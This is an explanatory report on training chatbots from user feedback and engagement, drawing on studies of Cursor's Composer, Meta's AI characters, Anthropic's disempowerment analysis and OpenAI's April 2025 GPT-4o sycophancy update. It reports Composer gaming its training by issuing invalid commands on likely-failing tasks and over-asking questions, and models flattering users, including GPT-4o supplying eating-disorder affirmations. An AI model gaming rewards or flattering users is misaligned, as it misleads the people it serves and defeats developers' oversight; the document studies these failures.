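Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the next message without any reward model. Their software calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its reply if it had known the user's response in advance:

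signal = log(probability with the response / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. When the model is shown the complaint, it assigns the extra words a lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 60% to 6%, its signal is −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to use that word in such replies. A heart reaction would have given the whole reply a single score, whereas this method identifies the words at fault.

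Training on 14,000 real conversations raised one small model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. When the user's next message was about something else, the training signal was close to zero, so these messages did little harm.

Messages that follow from the advice are more troubling. Suppose Ruth had asked for her resignation letter in the same chat. A model shown that request in advance might well assign a higher probability to advice to resign, and the training would then reinforce the advice because she took it. Kleine Buening and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot tell a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model into bad behaviour. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a model first decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict, and does not count silence, sarcasm, thanks for the effort or moving on. Ruth's request would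 probably have no effect on training under that rule, which seems right.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor already trains its Composer model on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%, and edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.3%.

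Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Training on hearts had reduced questions, while Cursor's training produced too many, and both results came from how the developer scored responses. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, since they complain when the work isn't done, and Cursor did catch and correct both problems.

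| Signal | What it can teach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Which replies move people to react | Silent users, factual errors |
| Correction in the next message | What was wrong, and often how to fix it | Whether other users would agree |
| Edit kept or product bought | Whether the user accepted the result | Why, and whether it was a good choice |

All of these signals can miss a failure that the user has not noticed. *GAUGE* (2026) had people rate conversations with AI agents on tasks where software could check whether the agent had succeeded. In 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, the agent had failed at the task, roughly the same as the failure rate overall. The raters were not the agents' own users, so the result casts doubt on annotators' ratings as well. Cursor's users often discover within the hour that their code does not run, but someone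 given bad advice about a job may not find out for months.

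## Engagement, approval and benefit to the user

Suppose a user decides to resign from her job after talking to ChatGPT, gives the response a thumbs-up, and returns the next day. OpenAI could count both the rating and the return visit as successes without knowing whether she made the right decision.

A developer can interpret a user's chat log as a sign of engagement, approval or benefit. Engagement means that the user came back or stayed longer. Approval means that they liked a reply. Benefit means that they ended up better off than they would have been with a different reply or no chatbot at all. The log contains very little information about benefit, and nobody can observe how the same person would have done with a different reply.

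Often the three go together. A programmer whose code finally runs is pleased, has saved an afternoon, and returns with the next bug. But it is easy to think of cases where they separate:

| Case | Did the user come back? | Did the user like it? | Was the user better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor makes a pupil work through fractions herself | Less often | Not much | Yes, by the exam |
| A companion chatbot keeps a lonely man talking until 2 a.m. | Every night | Yes | Probably not |
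| One correct answer gets a family's boiler running again | No need to | Yes, but nobody pressed a button | Yes |
| A customer has to use a shop's clumsy chatbot to get a refund | Four times | No | Barely |

A developer that counts messages would rate a clear answer about a boiler below a vaguer one that took five more questions to sort out. A chatbot that tutors students will lose users to any chatbot that simply gives them the answers, at least until an exam tests what they have learned. It is harder to judge whether a chatbot benefits a lonely man who talks to it. He lost something if he would otherwise have phoned his sister, but it may have helped him if he would otherwise have lain awake.

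### Training characters for engagement

Nie and colleagues say plainly that their goal in training Meta's AI characters was engagement. They went through 15 versions, all built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight to users between then and April 2025. Each new version faced the current one in a seven-day A/B test with two main measures:

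breadth = average over all users of (periods in which the user was active / periods in the test)

depth = total use / number of users who were active at all

If a period is a day, someone who chats on two of the seven days contributes 2/7 to breadth. Depth excludes people who never opened the chat.

Seven of the eight public versions raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues publish only percentage changes, so the size of these gains in days or minutes is unknown. If the average user had been active two days a week, 8.8% would mean one extra day about every six weeks. If depth counts minutes, 19.4% would raise 50 minutes a week to about an hour.

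Depth alone can mislead. Suppose 50 people chat for 10 minutes a week and another 50 chat for 100 minutes, which gives an average depth of 55 minutes. If a new version drives away half of the light users, depth rises to 70 minutes although nobody chats for longer. Breadth would fall in that case, so the rise in both measures is reassuring.

Users would surely want some of the changes Meta made. Earlier versions often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and Meta cut this failure from 75% to 1.5% on a set of hard examples. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. Other changes are harder to judge. Letting characters send pictures when users asked for them raised breadth by 1.7%, and a version that let characters send them unprompted, along with other improvements, added another 2.1%. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to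 60%, which could be welcome friendliness or flattery. Most versions combined several changes, so the tests cannot show how much engagement came from fixing faults and how much came from charm.

### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 was the exception. Its breadth barely moved (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%, although it had looked excellent on one of Meta's own checks, the reward model's win rate. This is how often the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's reply to the same prompt. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations, when successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%, but 43.7% on internal conversations, which came from people testing the characters for Meta.

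Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Version 12 also used far too many emojis. This failure led them to limit the win rate to 65%. They now aim for about 60% and treat a wide gap between the two rates as a warning. The three versions that followed these rules raised engagement again, but the rules are based on one failure in eight releases, so the exact numbers may not suit another product.

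Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less. If it had increased depth by keeping lonely people up at night, it would have passed the same tests, and the new safeguards would not have detected the problem.

The failure was one reason why Meta kept its user signal models, which predict how real users will react, out of direct reinforcement learning. The others were four biases that a chatbot could exploit:

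- **Delayed feedback.** People skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model comes to prefer long answers to questions.
- **Endings.** As with hearts, people often press thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when thanks and compliments are common.
- **Uneven ratios.** Romantic role-play and requests for images draw very different proportions of positive and negative reactions, so the model can score a reply by recognising the type of conversation.
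- **Earlier messages.** The model gives too much weight to how happy the user already was before the reply.

Meta still used two of these models, the ones that predicted a thumbs-up and a continued chat, to help rank candidate replies, and it trained the next version to imitate the best ones. This gives the chatbot less opportunity to exploit the models' mistakes, but the answer that fixes the boiler would still lose points for ending the conversation. The main reward came from a model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta was still pursuing engagement, but with a more reliable method.

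Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and wellbeing, yet none of their metrics measures users' wellbeing. They tracked refusals, emojis, lists, preachy replies and other features of the chatbot's writing. Their measure of positive tone also applies only to the replies, and a user reading a cheerful reply may be miserable. Meta's safety filters reject dangerous prompts and replies, but a lonely user's conversation may contain neither. A week is also too short to find out whether that user starts seeing less of their friends or gains the confidence to make new ones.

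### How people rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, came closer to measuring benefit. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. They call this disempowerment. One of Anthropic's illustrations is a person deciding whether to quit a job. In Ruth's case, a reply that convinced her she would find new work within weeks could distort her beliefs, and one that made the decision for her could distort her actions.

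Researchers used Anthropic's aggregate analysis tool on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

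These figures cover conversations that could do harm. Confirmed harm is rarer in the data, and a single transcript seldom contains enough evidence to establish it. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would pass that test on every conversation except the severe ones.

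Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it is not only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that users had adopted one of Claude's judgements or acted in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then told it "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs, some of whom had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result, still gave more thumbs-up than average.

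The reversal is weaker evidence than it first appears, because expressions of regret were among the signs the model looked for, and a person who has just written that Claude made her do something stupid is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The exception for false beliefs is more informative. It suggests that some people never notice the harm, so waiting longer before asking them for a rating would not help.

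The comparison also cannot show that users preferred the harmful reply to a better one, because they never saw a better one. People who choose to rate a conversation may differ from other users. Even so, if users had found these conversations unpleasant or manipulative, they would probably have rated them lower.

A developer that trained directly on thumbs ratings would therefore risk rewarding disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a more carefully built reward model has the same problem. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best from varying numbers of those answers. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, their share among the chosen answers should have risen as the number of answers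 grew, but it hardly changed. This reward model neither favoured such replies, as the users who pressed thumbs-up apparently did, nor discouraged them.

### Engagement targets at OpenAI

OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to record how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that the move was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

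That October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025). For GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, these signals came from asking users millions of times a day to choose between two replies. The article reports that early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning,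 but that people loved them. Daily users rose so much that one person who had worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o using users' choices between replies, which measure approval. It also used daily use, which measures engagement, to help decide which version to release. The update it withdrew in April 2025 for flattering users had done well on both measures. One measure is a useful check on another only if it reveals problems that the other doesn't, and in this case neither revealed the flattery.

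OpenAI defends its use of these measures, describing its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from carrying too much weight.

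Staff could pursue the goal of 5% more daily users by making ChatGPT faster and more reliable, which was also part of the December plan, or by making it harder to leave. The danger is that the second way may be quicker when a deadline is close. The pressure to grow continued. OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

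### Whether to give people what they come back for

There is a good argument for engagement as a measure. A user usually gives a thumbs-up before seeing how the advice turns out, but someone who returns in the tenth week has had nine weeks to find out whether the chatbot is useful. If it kept giving her broken code or recipes that failed, she would probably have left. Her decision to return also draws on things she knows about her life that OpenAI does not. Developers should do more work like Meta's repairs to its Hindi replies, and engagement is a sensible way to notice that the repairs helped.

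The argument is weaker when people cannot easily leave, when they make a decision only once, like Ruth's, or when they have a habit they would like to break. OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. However, people chose how much to use it, so unhappy people may have turned to it more often.

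The other argument is about who gets to decide what is good for the user. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less warm model in August 2025, scores of users complained, and Altman brought the old one back for paying customers. One user told him to treat the strong bonds people had formed with it as "a measure of success". A developer that overrides an adult's choice for that adult's own good is being paternalistic. OpenAI's staff had argued over this in 2020, when some thought it risky to let the companion app Replika use the company's technology and others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Sharma and colleagues found that users in the conversations they considered worrying had mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. The researchers acknowledge that the high ratings for these conversations might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

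I would not want a company to decide which friendships are good for a lonely man, and most readers probably feel the same.

But letting him talk to a companion for as long as he likes is different from training the companion on whatever makes him stay. A developer that does the latter influences how long he chooses to talk, then cites the result as evidence of what he wanted. If he tells the chatbot at ten o'clock that he wants to be in bed by eleven, a developer that respects his choices should have it remind him at eleven, even though this will shorten the session.

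Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, try to meet the objection by making optimisation for wellbeing optional. They argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing, and that ordinary preference training can remain the default for work such as coding and summarising. In the new mode, users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would have to give brief reasons when it disagreed, and the user could always overrule it.

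Anderson and colleagues argue against training on approval partly because a reply that is good once can be bad for the user when repeated. For example, a user might ask whether someone she likes has gone quiet because they have lost interest, and the chatbot might answer that they are probably just busy. That answer is fine once, but if she asks every few days for two months, it helps her avoid an obvious conclusion, even though each reply would still earn a good rating. Anderson and colleagues also cite research finding that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice without any improvement in their wellbeing.

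An optional mode mostly answers the charge of paternalism, though Anderson and colleagues concede that labels and defaults can still steer people. But it may miss the people who need it most, because a person who wants a coach has already noticed a problem. The man who talks until 2 a.m., or the user whose chatbot has agreed that the neighbours are spying on him, will probably stay with the default. Developers could reach them without overriding anyone's choice by not training the default to prolong conversations.

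### Measuring whether users are better off

Anderson and colleagues propose asking consenting users how they are doing days or weeks later. Psychologists already have short questionnaires for this. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people rate how much they agree with five statements about their life as a whole. The PERMA Profiler covers areas such as relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Researchers can add questions about the particular decision. OpenAI could ask Ruth six weeks after her resignation whether she would do the same again. Her answer would probably reveal more about the chatbot's advice than her overall life satisfaction would.

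A chatbot is a small part of most people's lives, so any average effect is likely to be small. A/B tests can deal with this because they already assign large numbers of people at random. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is

people needed per version ≈ 16 × (spread of scores / difference to detect)²

Scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale run from 5 to 35. If their standard deviation (spread) is 6 points, a developer needs about 6,400 answers for each of two versions of its product to detect a difference of 0.3 points between them. If only one user in twenty replies, it must ask 128,000 users per version. A company whose product has millions of users can reach that many people much more easily than a university can.

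An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If a new version lowered the scores of 1% of users by 10 points each and didn't change anyone else's, the average would fall by only 0.1 points, and the test above would probably miss it. So developers also need to look for acute distress directly. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That figure alone does not show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, but comparing the rate between two randomly assigned versions would show whether one was worse than the other.

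Surveys have their own problems. The users who are doing worst may not answer, and if one version of the chatbot makes more of them stop answering, it will look better than it is. Users with false beliefs may report that the chatbot helped them see the truth, just as they gave it a thumbs-up, so questions about beliefs need some check against the facts. A survey also gives the developer more sensitive information about people who may already have told it too much. Anderson and colleagues accept the privacy objection and ask for as little data as possible, but they point out that developers already train on substitutes such as engagement, and that nobody audits the long-term effects of these substitutes.

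Training on wellbeing would be harder than measuring it. If a user feels better after a month and 200 replies, it is unclear which replies helped. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to address this, from least to most expensive. A developer could reward features of single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping a user see another person's point of view. It could train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. Or it could compare whole conversations by whether people later regretted them.

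They suggest using follow-ups first to evaluate models, and to train them only where researchers have validated the answers. That order seems right. Without any new training method, a developer could start by refusing to release any version that raises daily use but lowers the survey scores. Once the scores become a reward, training may lead a chatbot to persuade people that they are doing well, because that can be easier than helping them.

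## How user feedback can reward sycophancy

Ruth gave a thumbs-up to the reply that told her to trust her instincts, although a question about her rent would have helped her more. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training a chatbot on ratings like Ruth's can make it more sycophantic, and OpenAI believes this contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025.

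### What counts as sycophancy

Pleasant replies are often fine, and so is agreement. Ruth might have received any of these:

| Reply to Ruth | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Thanks for the details, then a question about how she would pay the rent in the third month | Polite |
| Sympathy about the job, then a warning that two months' savings may run out before she finds another | Warm and candid |
| Agreement that she should resign, once she has mentioned a signed contract with a new employer | Justified agreement |
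| Encouragement to trust her instincts, with no mention of her savings | Sycophantic |

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or resistance. Its grading model rates each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, taking into account whether the user's claim is valid, refuted or contested. A reply that leaves out an important concern counts as leaning towards endorsement. The grading model matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

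A chatbot can also flatter a user while contradicting her. If she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her, it has disagreed with her but approved of what she did. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy.

Sycophancy is hard to measure when a user describes a quarrel, because the chatbot usually gets only one side and there is no fact to look up. Researchers often use verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who was at fault. The Decoder describes someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng and colleagues found that,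 across 11 models, chatbots endorsed the user's actions in 51% of cases where the forum had ruled against the user. Their best-known figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, appears to be the average percentage-point gap across three sets of prompts. The models include GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### From a rating to a habit

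The case against training on user feedback has four steps:

1. Users sometimes rate agreement above accuracy.
2. A reward built from their ratings therefore gives agreement extra credit.
3. Training on that reward amplifies the preference.
4. Tests based on the same ratings fail to reveal the problem.

Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence for the first step. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to affirm their actions or to disapprove of them. The other two, with about 800 people each, used imagined quarrels and ready-made replies. Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher for quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice.

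The affirming chatbot also left participants worse off by most people's standards. After discussing their own quarrels with it, they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

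These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how people would rate a reply acknowledging merit on both sides. One experiment included warm and neutral versions of both replies, and warmth made little difference to how popular either was. The participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later reconciled.

Preference data from ordinary use gives a weaker result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections in which people chose between replies, and counted how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one:

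| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

In Chatbot Arena, users chose the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that this preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as with correct factual claims. They conclude that the data does not support the simple claim that people teach models to flatter.

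That conclusion seems right for the three collections together, but Chatbot Arena is the most relevant to user feedback because real users vote there, and its results are more worrying. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The overall gap in Chatbot Arena also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. The two replies in each Chatbot Arena comparison usually come from different models, so some of the agreeable ones may have won for other reasons.

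The second step can happen even if users don't prefer flattery. If most of what users claim is true, good replies will mostly agree with them, and a reward model trained on users' choices may learn to score agreement highly in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it. This outcome isn't inevitable, since the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested at Anthropic neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering replies.

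Training on reward scores could plausibly amplify users' preference for agreement. A 59% preference means that users often chose the less agreeable reply. But a reward model that gives even slightly more credit for agreement will always score the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies higher.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested amplification with a model as the judge instead of users. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on instructions that emphasised a value and others on instructions that emphasised its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement grew steadily:

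| Training steps | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, the copies trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, only two percentage points more than copies trained with a neutral judge. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause trouble, whereas 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. So amplification happens, but this experiment does not suggest it is always large.

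### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of a case in which all four steps seem to have occurred. By April 2025, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. Training rewarded several things at once, including correctness, safety and replies that users liked.

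The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought the thumbs ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

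The new model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each model before release, and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few experts felt uneasy, and it chose to launch.

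The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

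By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another explanation from Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI's longer account does not give the reward weights or compare the update with a version trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from user feedback.

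The case also complicates the fourth step. The A/B test relied on ratings, choices between replies and usage, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become better at earning approval. But the automatic tests, which did not depend on what users liked, also missed the problem. User feedback after the launch helped OpenAI recognise its mistake within days.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, run an optional early trial for some updates, and announce small changes more fully.

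### How harmless changes add up

An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can cause trouble together. Suppose OpenAI's training scores two replies to Ruth. The candid one gets 0.80 from the primary reward and 0.40 for user approval. The flattering one gets 0.65 and 0.70. If approval has weight w, the total is

score = (1 − w) × primary reward + w × user approval

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
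|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The candid reply's score is 0.80 − 0.40w and the flattering reply's is 0.65 + 0.05w. They are equal when 0.15 = 0.45w, so flattery wins once w exceeds one third. More generally, if the candid reply leads by a on the primary reward and the flattering reply leads by b on approval, flattery wins when

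w > a / (a + b)

Suppose one team sets w at 0.25, which leaves the candid reply ahead. A second team changes the primary reward for an unrelated reason, and the flattering reply's score on it rises from 0.65 to 0.74. That change is also harmless by itself, because with no weight on approval the candid reply still wins, 0.80 to 0.74. With both changes, the flattering reply wins, 0.73 to 0.70.

Real training covers many prompts, each with its own threshold, so flattery would take over some subjects before others. The formula suggests that it would start where people badly want a particular answer (a large b) or where the primary reward scores good advice barely higher than bad (a small a). Personal advice fits both descriptions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy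 in 9% of such conversations with Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures are consistent with the formula, but they do not show that user ratings caused the sycophancy.

### Warmth as a cause

A developer can also make a model sycophantic without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and rewrote the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with known answers about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

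The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user expressed a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed the increase in errors.

Any extra training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which makes it unlikely that extra training alone caused the warm models' errors. The most likely explanation is that people who write warmly often soften bad news too, and the models learned both habits.

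Warmth and candour are still separate, as the second reply to Ruth shows, and a developer may be able to train for both. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it friendlier and reported no increase in flattery in internal tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. But one change was to use phrases such as "good question" more often. Many people would consider it flattery if the chatbot praised every question, even if that didn't count as flattery in OpenAI's tests.

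### What memory adds

ChatGPT's memory of Ruth might include that she is thinking of leaving her job. Such a profile could help it give her better advice, or make it more likely to tell her what she seems to want to hear.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a short profile based on that history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it contained no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

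| Model | Sycophantic without background | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the long history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the user also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. GPT-4o judged sycophancy, and its labels matched the majority of human labels 81.5% of the time.

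Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, written to provoke agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message.

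The two studies' results differ for long conversations without personal content. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, a long series of questions about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The studies used different models and filler text, and either could explain the difference. Both sets of results suggest that user profiles are a risk, and the size of that risk depends heavily on the model. OpenAI similarly noticed that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

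Memory could also shape how a chatbot explains the news. Jain and colleagues had the students rate political explanations that a model wrote with and without their chat history. The chat history moved the explanations towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and the shift was then about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

### Whether users notice

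Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five common ways to measure sycophancy, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer or telling the model about an invented user. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. The researchers suggest calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" until studies measure this perception. They also warn that some tests confuse sycophancy with ordinary personalisation.

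The warning about personalisation is fair, since a model that recommends a vegan recipe to a vegan has done nothing wrong. But users' perceptions are a poor test for the most harmful sycophancy, because people are more vulnerable to flattery when they mistake it for a neutral opinion. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the chatbot that affirmed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

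Many users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested the chatbot by proposing business ideas they knew to be bad. Others asked several chatbots the same question, or saw ChatGPT reverse its answer whenever they objected. One user had trained himself to skip the compliments.

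The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to flattery, so the study cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users notice it. Noticing flattery may not protect users much. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice changed their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

Some people want the validation. About 10% of the discussions that Noshin and colleagues analysed were positive about it and roughly as many were negative, though both figures come from a simple word count. People who were isolated or recovering from abuse said it helped them. Some of what they valued was probably not sycophancy under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, since acknowledging somebody's pain is appropriate. But another user, who had health anxiety, complained that ChatGPT kept her worrying by supplying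 illness statistics whenever she asked. A developer cannot tell from a thumbs-up which kind of support the user is rewarding.

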